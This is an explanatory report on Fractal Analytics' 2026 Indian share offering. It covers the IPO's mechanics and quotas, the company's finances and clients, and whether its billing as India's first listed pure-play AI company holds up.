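# Fractal Analytics' 2026 share offering and its billing as India's first listed pure-play AI company

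## What is Fractal Analytics, and how does a share offering in India work?

Fractal Analytics is a Mumbai company that sells data analysis and artificial intelligence (AI) services to large corporations, most of them outside India. In February 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors bought 31,523,948 shares at ₹900 each, for a total of ₹2,833.9 crore (a crore is ten million), according to the company's allotment notice of 13 February (Fractal Analytics, 2026). The company's lawyers put the total at US$314 million (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Trading began on 16 February on India's two main exchanges, the BSE and the National Stock Exchange (NSE), and the shares closed that day below the offer price. DealStreetAsia's *India*, a news report from the last day of bidding, described the IPO as the first by a "pure-play" Indian AI firm,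 meaning one that works only in AI.

### From a dot-com plan to private equity

Fractal was founded well before the present AI boom by five classmates from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, a leading business school: Srikanth Velamakanni, Pranay Agrawal, Nirmal Palaparthi, Pradeep Suryanarayana and Ramakrishna Reddy. The fullest account of the early years, AJuniorVC's blog post *Can 25,000 Cr Fractal Take Enterprise AI from India Globally?* (2025), says that in 2001 each founder put in ₹200,000 and the five rented a one-bedroom flat in the Mumbai suburb of Andheri to build a consumer internet business. However, Fractal Analytics' *Price Band Advertisement* (2026) shows that the company was incorporated as Fractal Communications on 28 March 2000, with all five classmates among its seven original signatories. It took its present name in May 2004.

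The dot-com crash ended the founders' internet plan within months, and they turned to statistics. ICICI Bank hired them in 2001 to build a credit scorecard, a model that uses customer data to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Until then, branch managers had judged applicants from a file and perhaps a meeting. AJuniorVC calls the scorecard India's first statistical model for consumer credit. Other banks followed, but the contracts were small, and the founders kept the company going partly by taking jobs where the client paid only for results. Gulu Mirchandani of the electronics maker Onida invested $600,000. Revenue did not pass $1 million until 2005. Indian clients liked pilots but rarely followed them with large budgets, so that year the founders moved their sales base to New York and kept the analysts in Mumbai.

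The founders then fell out over how fast to grow. Some wanted to expand cautiously in India, others to spend heavily abroad. In 2007, when the company had about 100 employees and $4 million in revenue, they held a selection process for a single chief executive and chose Velamakanni. Reddy and Suryanarayana left soon afterwards. Venture capital firms had refused to invest until the founders settled the dispute, and by the time they did, the 2008 financial crisis had cut off venture funding. A year later General Motors, which provided almost a tenth of the company's revenue, went bankrupt.

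Fractal Analytics' *Abridged Prospectus* (2026) lists only two of the five classmates, Velamakanni and Agrawal, among the company's "promoters". In Indian law, promoters are the people a company identifies as its founders or controllers, and they have special duties in an offering. Velamakanni is group chief executive and Agrawal sits on the board.

Large outside investors invested in Fractal late. The American private equity firm TA Associates invested $25 million in 2013, and Khazanah, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $100 million in 2016. In early 2019, funds advised by the private equity firm Apax Partners invested $200 million, buying both new shares and shares from earlier investors, according to *Kirkland Represents Funds Advised by Apax Partners on Investment in Fractal Analytics* (2019), by the funds' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. Their stake was roughly 45%, according to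 *TPG invests $360m in India's Fractal* (Niessner, 2022).

TPG, another private equity firm, followed in January 2022 with $360 million. Again, some of the money bought new shares and some went to the Apax funds, which stayed on as a major shareholder, according to the parties' announcement in Apax's *Fractal announces US$ 360 million investment from TPG* (2022). The company did not disclose a valuation. Velamakanni put it at over $1 billion in Business Insider India's *AI startup Fractal is now a unicorn after raising $360 million funding* (2022), and senior managers told Shinde, in *PE firm TPG invests $360 mn in AI and analytics services firm*, that it was well above that. Both estimates come from management and give only a minimum. Business Insider India also put the total Fractal had raised at $685 million, which is the exact sum of the four private equity and sovereign fund deals. That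 overstates what the company received, because part of the Apax and TPG money went to existing shareholders who were selling shares.

Just before the offering, TPG's holding company was the largest shareholder, with about 25% of the shares, while the five promoters together held about 18%. Rohan Haldea, a partner at Apax, chaired the board. Private equity funds eventually have to sell their investments, and a stock market listing is one common way to do so.

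### The steps of the offering

An Indian IPO can combine two kinds of share sale at the same price. In a fresh issue, the company sells new shares and receives the money. In an offer for sale, existing shareholders sell their own shares and receive the money. Fractal's offering combined a fresh issue of ₹1,023.5 crore with an offer for sale of ₹1,810.4 crore, so about 64% of what buyers paid went to existing shareholders.

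Only a public limited company may offer shares to the public. Fractal had been a private limited company since 2013 and converted back to a public one in May 2024. The formal process began on 12 August 2025, when the four banks managing the offering, Kotak Mahindra Capital, Morgan Stanley, Axis Capital and Goldman Sachs (2025), sent a draft prospectus to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). The plan at that point was to raise up to ₹4,900 crore, which The Week's *AI solutions provider Fractal Analytics files draft papers* (2025) reported the next day. The filing fee was 0.1% of the offering's estimated size, or ₹4.9 crore before tax.

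SEBI reviews such a draft and sends back observations. It does not approve the shares or vouch for the document, and buyers must judge for themselves whether the price is sensible. Indian rules also require a company's promoters, such as its founders, to commit shares equal to 20% of the company after the offering. Fractal's promoters did not have enough, so GLM Family Trust, a large shareholder outside the promoter group, agreed to commit some of its own shares to make up the difference. The two exchanges gave their approval in principle on 14 October 2025.

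On 2 February 2026 Fractal filed the red herring prospectus, the offer document that investors use when they bid. It is complete except for the final price and the number of shares. The company had fixed the size of the offering in rupees, so a lower price would have meant more shares. The total had shrunk to ₹2,833.9 crore, 42% less than in August.

Fractal and its banks then set the price band, the range within which investors may bid. The band was ₹857 to ₹900 per share, entirely below the price buyers had paid in a private sale of shares in July 2025. The offering would have been about 33.1 million shares at the bottom of the band and about 31.6 million at the top.

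The company published its price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), the share price divided by yearly profit per share, along with the price band. Profit per share in the fiscal year to March 2025 (FY25; Indian fiscal years are named after the year in which they end) was ₹13.36, counting the extra shares that staff options and similar instruments could create. At ₹900 a share, that gives a P/E of 67.37. The P/E of the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies, was 22.35 on 3 February, so a buyer of Fractal was paying about three times as much for each rupee of past profit as a buyer of the index. Fractal's ratio is also based on one good year after a loss. Using the weighted three-year average profit per share in the same advertisement, ₹7.71, the P/E would be about 117. A fast-growing company can deserve a high P/E, but its profits then have to rise enough to justify the price.

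Fractal allocated shares to anchor investors on Friday 6 February, before public bidding opened the following week. SEBI's *Issue of Capital and Disclosure Requirements Regulations* (2018) define an anchor investor as an institution that applies for at least ₹10 crore of shares. Anchors receive their allocation before the public can bid, and in return they must hold the shares for a set time. The company and its banks choose which anchors get shares and how many. Forty-one anchors took part at ₹900 a share, so the public knew before bidding that large funds had paid the top of the price band.

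Everyone else bid from Monday 9 to Wednesday 11 February, in lots of 16 shares, so the smallest bid at the top price was ₹14,400. In this process, called book building, investors state how many shares they want and at what price within the band, the banks add up the demand at each price, and the company sets a price at which it can sell the whole offering. Small investors may also bid at the "cut-off", which means accepting whatever price results. The bidder's bank blocks the sum in the account but does not transfer it at this stage. Small investors can lower or withdraw a bid until bidding closes, but institutions and other large bidders cannot.

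In practice, the bids varied little in price. Of the 52.4 million shares in the exchanges' final count of bids, 90% were at exactly ₹900, the top of the price band, and 9% were at the cut-off. Only 0.57% were below ₹900. This is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it might seem, because investors can't bid above the band and get nothing if they bid below the final price. Anyone who wants the shares therefore has a strong reason to bid the maximum.

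The final prospectus, which includes the price, is dated 11 February. The company worked with the NSE to allot the shares on 12 February. If a class of large buyers had asked for more than its quota, each bidder in it received a proportionate part. Any shares a class left unclaimed went to others. The shares went into buyers' accounts on 13 February, the banks released any money not needed, and trading opened on Monday 16 February.

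### Why three-quarters of the offer went to institutions

Indian rules divide buyers into three classes. Qualified institutional buyers are mutual funds, insurers, foreign funds and similar professionals. Retail individual investors are people who bid for up to ₹200,000 of shares. Non-institutional investors, typically wealthy individuals and companies, bid for more than ₹200,000 but are not regulated institutions. Fractal also reserved 736,196 shares for its employees, at a discount of ₹85 per share. The quotas for the three classes apply to the remaining shares, called the "net offer".

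| Class of buyer | Quota, % of net offer | Shares in the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, as anchor investors | 45 | 13,869,499 |
| Institutions, in the public bidding | 30 | 9,246,334 |
| Non-institutional, bids above ₹1 million | 10 | 3,082,111 |
| Non-institutional, bids of ₹200,000 to ₹1 million | 5 | 1,541,055 |
| Retail | 10 | 3,082,110 |

The law required Fractal to set aside at least 75% for institutions because it could not show the record of profits that the ordinary route requires. Under Regulation 6(1)(b), in SEBI's *Eligibility requirements for an initial public offer* (2018), a company must have made an operating profit in each of the three preceding full years, averaging at least ₹15 crore. The other conditions in Regulation 6(1) concern assets, net worth and recent changes of name. The banks' checklist for SEBI identifies 6(1)(b) as the condition Fractal did not meet.

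The threshold is small for a company of this size, about $1.7 million. Fractal's problem was the requirement to make a profit every year. ICICI Direct (2026), a brokerage, put its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at minus ₹116 crore in FY23, ₹73 crore in FY24 and ₹350 crore in FY25. These average about ₹102 crore, far above the threshold. Before exceptional items and tax, Fractal itself reported losses of ₹210.5 crore in FY23 and ₹25 crore in FY24, then a profit of ₹211 crore in FY25. Neither measure is necessarily the "operating profit" of the regulation, but both show a loss for FY23. The company did report a net profit of ₹194.4 crore that year, but it came from exceptional items. Waiting for the FY26 accounts would have pushed FY23 out of the three-year window, though FY24 would have stayed in it.

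A company in this position may still list under Regulation 6(2). It must sell through book building, undertake to allot at least 75% of the net offer to qualified institutional buyers, and refund all the subscription money if it cannot. The reasoning is probably that professionals can judge a business with recent profits better than small savers can. The rule also limits how much of the risk the public can take on, and for Fractal it capped the retail quota at about ₹277 crore of shares. If institutions had not bought their required share, the whole offering would have failed regardless of retail demand.

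## How does Fractal make its money?

Fractal earns nearly all its revenue by assigning teams of analysts, engineers and designers to solve business problems for very large companies. Its prospectus calls the market for this work "data, analytics and AI (DAAI) services", which covers preparing a company's data, analysing it and building AI systems that use it. Fractal's teams help the client's managers make decisions, such as what to charge or how much to stock, whereas traditional IT contractors mostly keep a client's systems running.

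### From sales records to a tool that staff use

The Daily Brief's *Is AI cannibalizing smartphones and laptops?*, from the brokerage Zerodha, explains Fractal's work with an imaginary manufacturer of protein bars. The manufacturer knows how often its customers buy and where they live, and wants to decide how to design the bar, what to charge, and which shops should stock more of it and when.

The first job is usually to clean the data. A large manufacturer might record shipments in one system, shop sales in another and advertising in a third, with different product codes in each. Engineers have to join these records and correct the errors before anyone can trust calculations based on them, and this takes much of the effort. According to The Daily Brief, data work still dominates the DAAI market, and AI in the strict sense is the smaller part.

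Analysts then build a statistical model. For pricing they might use regression, a method that estimates how much sales change when the price changes and everything else, such as the season, stays the same. The manufacturer can use the model to simulate a price rise and estimate how likely various results are. It can then try the new price in a few cities, and the analysts can correct the model if actual sales differ from the forecast.

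Finally, the people who set prices or order stock need to use the model without an analyst's help, so someone has to build it into software. Fractal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes one such product, Cogentiq eCommerce, which is meant to help consumer goods companies avoid running out of stock and cut wasteful spending. It is part of Cogentiq, Fractal's platform for building and running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) inside a client company.

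Fractal charges clients in four ways, according to the management discussion in its August 2025 draft prospectus, which the brokerage India Infoline reprinted. In a fixed-price contract, Fractal and the client agree on the scope and price at the start. In a time-and-material contract, the client pays for the hours, days or months Fractal's staff work. Some clients pay for an agreed output, and others pay a subscription or licence fee for software. Fractal does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from products.

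### How a small contract grows

A new client often starts with one team and one problem. Fractal's sales group wins new clients and works out with them which problem to tackle first. Once the relationship has matured, one of Fractal's industry groups takes over the account and looks for more work. That group may solve another problem for the same department, take a successful tool to a new location or approach a different department. The Daily Brief describes one client where Fractal began with a single team and ended up working with more than 50 teams and over 200 people.

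The contracts make this kind of growth easy because a master agreement sets the general terms, and each new piece of work needs only its own statement of scope, timing and price. According to *Fractal Analytics Limited IPO Note* (2026), a broker's summary of the prospectus, client agreements usually last two to nine years. However, the revenue depends on the individual pieces of work, so a client can probably cut its spending well before the agreement ends.

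Net revenue retention compares what the clients Fractal had at the start of a period paid in that period with what they paid in the one before. In FY25 it was 121.3%, according to Fractal's *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), a chapter of the red herring prospectus. For every ₹100 these clients had paid in FY24, they paid ₹121.30 in FY25. In the six months to September 2025 the figure was 114.0%, so their spending was still growing, but more slowly.

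These figures suggest that Fractal grows mainly by selling more to existing clients. Revenue in its main segment rose 25.1% in FY25, and existing clients seem to have provided about 85% of that increase. In the following half-year they provided roughly three-quarters. These shares are approximate because net revenue retention and total segment revenue do not cover exactly the same clients. If they did, retention could not have been 110.2% in FY24 while segment revenue grew only 9.8%. Fractal's definition of retention mentions clients that reduce their spending but not clients that leave, so the measure may exclude lost clients and slightly overstate retention.

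The slowdown has also lasted longer than one half-year. Net revenue retention was 151.0% in FY23, and Fractal (2026) reported after the listing that it had fallen to 112% by the first quarter of 2026.

### Who the clients are

Fractal divides its business into two reporting segments. Fractal.ai, the main services and products business, had FY25 revenue of ₹27,037 million (₹10 million is one crore), almost 98% of the group's total. Fractal Alpha, a group of small AI businesses with separate management, had ₹644 million. The group's revenue was ₹27,654 million after subtracting ₹27 million that the segments charged each other.

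Fractal Alpha includes Asper.ai, which sells planning software to manufacturers and retailers, and Analytics Vidhya, which sells AI training. The segment's revenue grew 76% in FY25, but it lost ₹283 million, down from ₹616 million two years earlier. PL Capital's brokerage report *Fractal Analytics* (2026) assumes that the segment will break even in FY27. At its present size, Fractal Alpha affects the group's profit margin much more than the group's revenue.

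In its Fractal.ai segment, the company concentrates on what it calls "Must Win Clients", which have more than $10 billion in revenue, more than $20 billion in market value or more than 30 million customers. According to Fractal Analytics, it had 122 of these clients in September 2025, and they provided 79.6% of the segment's revenue, down from 89.8% in FY23. Their share fell because other clients increased their spending from about ₹2,000 million in FY23 to ₹5,200 million in FY25.

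Consumer goods and retail companies are the largest group of clients, but healthcare has grown fastest, with revenue 49% higher in the six months to September 2025 than a year before. The table shows each industry's share of Fractal.ai revenue.

| Industry | FY23 | FY25 | Six months to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and retail | 40.9% | 39.3% | 37.5% |
| Technology, media and telecom | 28.3% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
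| Healthcare and life sciences | 11.1% | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 14.4% | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| Others, mainly energy, travel and industrials | 5.3% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

Clients outside India provided 92.4% of Fractal's revenue in that half-year. The United States accounted for 64.9% and Europe for 21.0%, up from 17.3% a year earlier. More than 70% of revenue is in US dollars, while rupees make up a larger share of costs than of revenue, so a stronger rupee lowers Fractal's profit. Fractal offsets part of this risk with currency contracts.

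Revenue also depends on a small number of clients. In the six months to September 2025, the ten largest provided 54.2% of Fractal.ai revenue, and the next ten provided 18.0%. The top ten in FY25 included Philips, Mars, Mondelez and C3 AI, an American company that sells AI software to businesses and is also a Fractal partner. The others did not agree to be named.

The Daily Brief argues that this concentration is the downside of growing inside existing accounts, which increasingly skews revenue towards a few large clients. The figures only partly support this. The top ten clients' share has stayed between 51% and 55% since FY23, and fell slightly in FY25 because smaller clients' spending grew faster. But the top twenty's share rose from 67.0% in FY23 to 72.2% in the latest half-year.

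Client concentration is a risk even when it holds steady. Large clients can press for discounts, and trouble at one or two of them can affect revenue from a whole industry group. This happened soon after the listing, when revenue from technology, media and telecom clients fell 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Fractal attributed the fall to "client-specific issues".

### The accounts up to September 2025

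The table shows the group's main results in millions of rupees. "H1" means the first half of the fiscal year, from April to September.

| ₹ million | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | H1 FY25 | H1 FY26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 19,854 | 21,963 | 27,654 | 13,007 | 15,590 |
| Profit before exceptional items and tax | −2,105 | −250 | 2,110 | 530 | 1,036 |
| Net profit | 1,944 | −547 | 2,206 | 729 | 709 |
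| Adjusted EBITDA | 1,343 | 2,321 | 4,821 | 2,062 | 2,332 |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 6.8% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| Operating cash flow | −306 | 1,595 | 3,970 | 79 | −214 |

Revenue grew 10.6% in FY24 and 25.9% in FY25. Part of the difference came from Neal Analytics, a firm that Fractal had bought a few years earlier. PL Capital calculates that revenue would have grown about 20% in FY24 without it.

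An exceptional gain from Qure.ai, which makes AI software for reading medical scans, turned Fractal's FY23 loss into a net profit. Fractal had treated Qure.ai as a subsidiary and included all of its revenue and costs in its own accounts, but from 1 April 2022 Fractal no longer counted as controlling it. Accounting rules treat such a change as if the parent had sold the subsidiary and bought back its remaining stake at the current market value. That value was far above the figure in Fractal's books, so Fractal recorded a gain of ₹5,410 million.

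A write-down of ₹171 million on software and other intangible assets reduced the exceptional gain to ₹5,239 million. Adding this gain to the loss of ₹2,105 million gives a profit before tax of ₹3,134 million, and subtracting tax of ₹1,190 million leaves the reported profit of ₹1,944 million. The gain brought in no cash, and operating cash flow was negative that year, so the loss is a more useful measure of how the business was doing in FY23.

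Fractal must still record its share of Qure.ai's losses in its accounts. That share was ₹438 million in the six months to September 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to B S R & Co.'s *Independent Auditor's Examination Report on Restated Consolidated Financial Information* (2026).

The FY25 result is much healthier, but one-off items helped here too. Fractal recorded another exceptional gain, of ₹270 million. A cut in India's capital gains tax also let it cancel ₹370 million of tax it had expected to pay in future. As a result, its tax charge was only 7.3% of profit. Without these two items and the small tax charge on the gain, net profit would have been about ₹1,610 million, and the price-to-earnings ratio at the ₹900 issue price would be about 92 rather than the 67.37 that the company published. But Fractal's ₹297 million share of the associate's loss, which has little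 to do with its main business, also reduced FY25 profit.

One-off items also distort the half-year comparison. Net profit fell slightly, from ₹729 million to ₹709 million, although profit before exceptional items and tax almost doubled. In the earlier half-year, net profit was higher than profit before exceptional items and tax, so it must have included exceptional gains or tax credits.

**Adjusted EBITDA.** EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Fractal's adjusted version adds back the cost of staff share options, related cash bonuses and retention bonuses for staff at companies it has bought. It also excludes other income, exceptional items and the associate's losses. Excluding exceptional items makes the years easier to compare. The case for adding back staff costs is weaker, since employees would presumably want higher salaries without the options and bonuses.

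These staff costs came to ₹1,322 million in FY25, or 27% of adjusted EBITDA. In FY23 they were ₹2,507 million, almost twice that year's adjusted EBITDA. Counting them as expenses gives the lower EBITDA figures that ICICI Direct published. EBITDA rose sharply on either measure, but in FY23 only the adjusted figure was positive.

The Daily Brief says Fractal's EBITDA margin rose from 10.7% in FY23 to 18.8% in FY25, but those figures are the adjusted margin of the Fractal.ai segment alone. The group's adjusted EBITDA margin rose from 6.8% to 17.4%. In FY25, nearly all of the gap between the two came from Fractal Alpha's losses, which the segment figure excludes. The segment figures therefore make the group look more profitable than it was and hide part of its improvement. The unadjusted EBITDA margin fell from 22.0% to 14.4%, which is also misleading because the FY23 figure includes the gain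 on Qure.ai.

In the six months to September 2025, Fractal reported a profit, but its operations used ₹214 million more cash than they brought in. The Daily Brief attributes this to the company paying off more of what it owed and having more revenue it had not yet billed. Fractal records revenue as work progresses, so its accounts can show a profit before the cash arrives. On many fixed-price projects, for example, it can record half the price once it has incurred half the expected costs, even if it has not yet invoiced the client.

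The *IPO Note* lists the negative cash flow as a concern, and The Daily Brief says it is "not a small issue". It would be a significant issue if it continued. But operating cash flow was also low in the first half of the previous year, at ₹79 million, and still reached ₹3,970 million for the full year. Over the twelve months to September 2025, it was about ₹3,680 million. Fractal may collect most of its cash in the second half of the year, although two years of half-year figures are too few to be sure.

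### How much each employee brings in

Fractal's largest cost is its staff. In FY25 it spent ₹20,048 million on salaries, bonuses and other benefits, and another ₹798 million on share options. Together these equalled 75.4% of revenue. Cloud computing and communications, a cost that grows as clients use more generative AI, came to only about 1.5%.

Fractal's FY25 revenue of ₹27,654 million works out to about ₹5.3 million, or roughly $60,000, for each of its 5,254 year-end employees. Staff costs were about ₹4 million per employee, leaving ₹1.3 million for offices, software, travel and everything else before any profit. To increase revenue from most of its work, Fractal needs more people, higher prices or better use of the people it has, whereas a company that mainly licensed software could sell another copy without hiring anyone.

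Between FY23 and FY25, Fractal's revenue grew 39% while its headcount grew 24%, so revenue per employee rose from ₹4.7 million to ₹5.3 million. Staff costs, including stock options, fell from 89.0% of revenue to 75.4%. According to the management discussion that India Infoline reprinted, Fractal raised its prices, kept more of its staff busy on client work and changed the mix of skills and locations on its projects. Lower spending on options also helped, because Fractal had already expensed most of the options it granted in FY22.

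In the latest half-year, Fractal looked more like an ordinary services business. Revenue grew 19.9% from a year earlier and the number of employees grew 20.3%, to 5,722, so revenue per employee stopped rising. The adjusted EBITDA margin fell from 15.9% to 15.0%.

This dependence on people makes profit sensitive to wages. If salaries and benefits had been 5% higher in FY25, Fractal's costs would have risen by about ₹1,000 million. Unless it had been able to charge clients more, that would have cut its profit before exceptional items and tax by nearly half. Voluntary staff turnover has fallen, though, from 23.7% in FY23 to 15.7% in the year to September 2025.

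## Is Fractal a pure-play AI company, and was it India's first to list?

Fractal does little besides data, analytics and AI work for businesses, but much of that work is data preparation and ordinary statistics, so it is a pure-play AI company only if AI is defined to include them. That definition would also include LatentView Analytics, an Indian data analytics firm that listed in 2021, so Fractal would not be India's first to list.

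### Where the label comes from

In its red herring prospectus, Fractal calls itself "India's leading pure-play enterprise AI company", where "enterprise" means that it sells mainly to businesses. It cites a report by Everest Group, a research firm that rates technology service providers. Everest Group (2026) discloses at the start that Fractal commissioned and paid for the report, and describes the contents as "research opinions or viewpoints" and not as statements of fact. Indian companies often commission industry reports before an offering, but investors still had good reason to check the label because it came from a firm that Fractal was paying.

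The wording also varies. Later in the same chapter, Fractal calls itself a "leading pure-play enterprise data, analytics, and AI company". Everest Group uses this longer phrase when it compares Fractal with competitors. The broker ICICI Securities repeats it in its review of the offering, *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026).

The longer phrase covers the whole DAAI market, of which AI is the smaller part. Everest Group estimates that companies worldwide paid outside providers $143 billion for DAAI services in FY25, of which $46 billion, or 32.1%, went to what it calls "core AI-led" services. That category includes advice on AI, building and maintaining models, and older kinds of machine learning such as demand forecasting. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for only about $14 billion.

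So even with a generous definition of AI, about two-thirds of the spending in Fractal's market was on something else, and "AI company" was not a fair description of a typical DAAI firm when Fractal listed. Everest Group expects core AI services to reach 55.4% of the market by FY30, which would make the description fair.

Fractal's FY25 revenue of roughly $330 million was about 0.2% of the DAAI market, so "leading" does not refer to its size. Everest Group points instead to its growth and range. Fractal's revenue grew 18.0% a year between FY23 and FY25, compared with 11.0% for the market. Everest Group also put the company in the top category of its ratings of specialist providers in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

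### The claim that Fractal has no listed peers

An Indian prospectus normally compares the company's price-to-earnings ratio and other measures with those of similar listed companies. Fractal's has a heading for this comparison but gives no figures for other companies. Instead, Fractal argues that no listed company in India or abroad has a similar business model, and contrasts itself with three groups of competitors. The examples in the table come from Everest Group.

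| Group | Examples | How Fractal says they differ from it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad IT services firms | Accenture, Coforge, Globant, Happiest Minds, Persistent Systems | They also sell cloud, cybersecurity and other IT services. They have fewer patents per employee and have not reported building generative AI foundation models. |
| Analytics services firms | Artefact, LatentView, Quantiphi, Quantium, Tiger Analytics, Tredence | They mainly sell custom services, often with strengths in only a few industries or functions. They have few patents and little generative AI software. |
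| AI software sellers | C3.ai, Palantir | They earn much of their revenue from software licences, and their services mostly support that software. They have not reported building generative AI foundation models. |

The contrast with broad IT firms is reasonable, since Accenture sells far more than data and AI work and its share price reflects its whole business. The contrast with Palantir and C3.ai is also accurate, but it makes Fractal look less like an AI product company. Fractal says it adds services to "its product portfolio", but nearly all its revenue comes from services. The company also compares itself to Palantir when it helps. Velamakanni, the chief executive, saw Palantir's progress with its own platform as validation of Cogentiq's potential, according to Kapoor in *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes*.

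Fractal's case is weakest against the analytics services firms. Fractal sets them apart because they "primarily operate as services firms", but so does Fractal. The remaining differences are its patents, its generative AI models, a few consumer products and its investment in Analytics Vidhya, whose online community has 4.9 million registered users. These differences are real but account for little of what Fractal earns.

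Everest Group calls this middle group "pure-play DAAI service providers", almost the same as the longer label it gives Fractal. One member, LatentView, was already listed in India. It was not an exact match for Fractal, but peers rarely are, and investors still find rough comparisons useful. Without that comparison, a buyer reading the prospectus could see that Fractal's P/E was 67 but not how investors were valuing the nearest Indian equivalent.

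### Fractal's own models and patents

The best argument for the AI label is that Fractal builds models as well as applying them. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad collection of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Everest Group credits Fractal with four generative AI foundation models, and found that no other company in its comparison had reported any. Its descriptions suggest that the four are:

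- Vaidya, which answers medical questions and can interpret images as well as text
- Kalaido.ai, which makes pictures from descriptions in several Indian languages
- Fathom-R1-14B, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers
- Fathom DeepResearch, which searches for evidence and writes reports, using two smaller models

Some of these have performed well. Fathom-R1-14B beat two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini (on its low setting), on two American mathematics competitions from 2025. It also beat a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with more than twice as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Soon after the listing, Fractal reported that Vaidya.ai 2.0 was the first model to score above 50 on the hard version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical reasoning, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3.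 PiEvolve, a Fractal system that does machine learning research, ranked among the best on another OpenAI test, MLE-Bench.

These results show that Fractal has capable AI researchers. They are weaker evidence about its business, since a company can build a good model without earning much from it. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Some of Fractal's systems also run on other companies' models. According to Everest Group, Pioneer, Fractal's agent for software and data science work, achieved its best results using OpenAI's o3-mini.

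Cogentiq, the AI agent platform, is closer to Fractal's main business. It includes ready-made agents, connections to a client's other software, and controls over security and record-keeping, so a client can use it for many tasks, unlike a custom pricing model, which does only one.

Fractal had 28 granted patents and 38 applications on 19 January 2026. Everest Group counts patents for the same invention separately in each country, and also counts later additions to an application separately, so the number of distinct inventions is probably smaller than 28. Six of the granted patents belong to Asper.ai, the planning software business in the Fractal Alpha segment. The 28 do not include the 40 patents granted to Qure.ai, the medical imaging company in which Fractal now has only a minority stake.

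### The model for the IndiaAI Mission

Fractal also agreed to build a model under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI in India. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the government was supporting 12 Indian models, and developers could have up to 25% of their computing costs covered through grants and equity. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government chose eight new organisations to build models, including Fractal, the IT services company Tech Mahindra and the BharatGen consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

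Fractal first planned a family of models. Velamakanni wrote that they would range from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, alongside specialised medical models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. By the time of the offering, the main project was a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model for healthcare, about five times the size of Fathom-R1-14B.

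Training a model of this size takes many specialised chips, and Fractal was waiting for the government to allocate it Nvidia H100 processors. "We don't have the compute yet," Velamakanni said, in remarks Kapoor reported around the time of the offering. Fractal had moved the launch to 15 August 2026, and meeting that date depended on the chips arriving soon.

The cost is less certain. Kapoor put the government's contribution at ₹120 crore, or 25% of the project's total cost, with Fractal paying 60% of computing and other costs. Those shares leave 15% unexplained, and the government describes the 25% limit as applying only to computing. Kapoor's article also carries a warning that some of its content may be AI-generated and contain errors. If ₹120 crore were a quarter of the total, the project would cost ₹480 crore, more than twice Fractal's FY25 net profit.

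Fractal does not appear to have launched the model on its target date or in the months that followed. On 14 August, the day before the target, it instead announced a test version of a WhatsApp health chatbot for Mumbai's city government. In the press release, published by Business Standard as *Fractal's Vaidya.ai Powers BMC Health AI Chatbot on WhatsApp for Mumbai* (2026), Fractal still described the IndiaAI model as one the government had selected it to build.

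The chatbot, which uses Vaidya.ai, explains laboratory reports in plain language, in English, Marathi and some other languages, and helps people find a nearby city clinic or hospital. Vaidya.ai is separate from the IndiaAI project, although both concern healthcare and the press release mentions them together. Vaidya.ai 2.0 was already setting benchmark records early in the year, when Fractal was still waiting for the government's chips.

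Other developers moved faster. By February 2026, Sarvam AI had launched two models under the programme and BharatGen had launched one, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. Sarvam's larger model had about 106 billion parameters, more than Fractal was planning. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported further releases from Soket Labs and ZenteiQ on 4 November. Chariot Artificial Intelligence followed later that month, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

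BharatGen and ZenteiQ were in the same group of eight as Fractal, so the programme's timetable alone does not explain the delay. But ZenteiQ's models are much smaller, at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and would have needed far less computing. It is unclear whether Fractal has received its chips. In February, the IndiaAI project was evidence of Fractal's ambition and the government's confidence in the company, but anyone judging the AI label had no finished model to assess.

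### How much of Fractal's revenue comes from AI?

"Pure-play" describes what a company sells, so revenue is a better test of the label than patents or benchmark scores. The main performance figures in the prospectus break down revenue by industry, region and client size, but not by type of work. At the time of the offering, investors could not see how much revenue came from products.

Fractal has since said that products, including Cogentiq, provided 4% of its revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026). Product revenue was running at more than ₹150 crore a year, up 39% from a year earlier. Total revenue grew 20%, so products' share was rising slowly. If both growth rates continued, it would take about six years to reach 10%.

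The 4% figure supports The Daily Brief's view that Fractal is "services-first", but not its view that Fractal is "at its core, an analytics company rather than a pure AI company". A services firm could still be a pure-play AI company if all its services were AI services. When a Fractal team builds a machine learning model to forecast demand, it is doing AI work even if the client pays by the hour.

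The product figure also leaves out software that Fractal does not sell separately. Everest Group found that the company had built a large collection of tools that its staff use on client projects. Clients pay for these tools as part of the service, so Fractal's own technology probably contributes to much more than 4% of its revenue.

A better measure would be the share of revenue from AI work of any kind. Fractal's usual revenue breakdowns do not show this, but Everest Group's market estimate gives a rough starting point. If Fractal's mix of work had matched the market's in FY25, about 32% of its revenue, or ₹890 crore, would have come from core AI services. The real share may well be higher, since Fractal has invested more in AI than most of its competitors, but it would have to be about three times the 32% estimate for Fractal to be a pure-play AI company in the strict sense.

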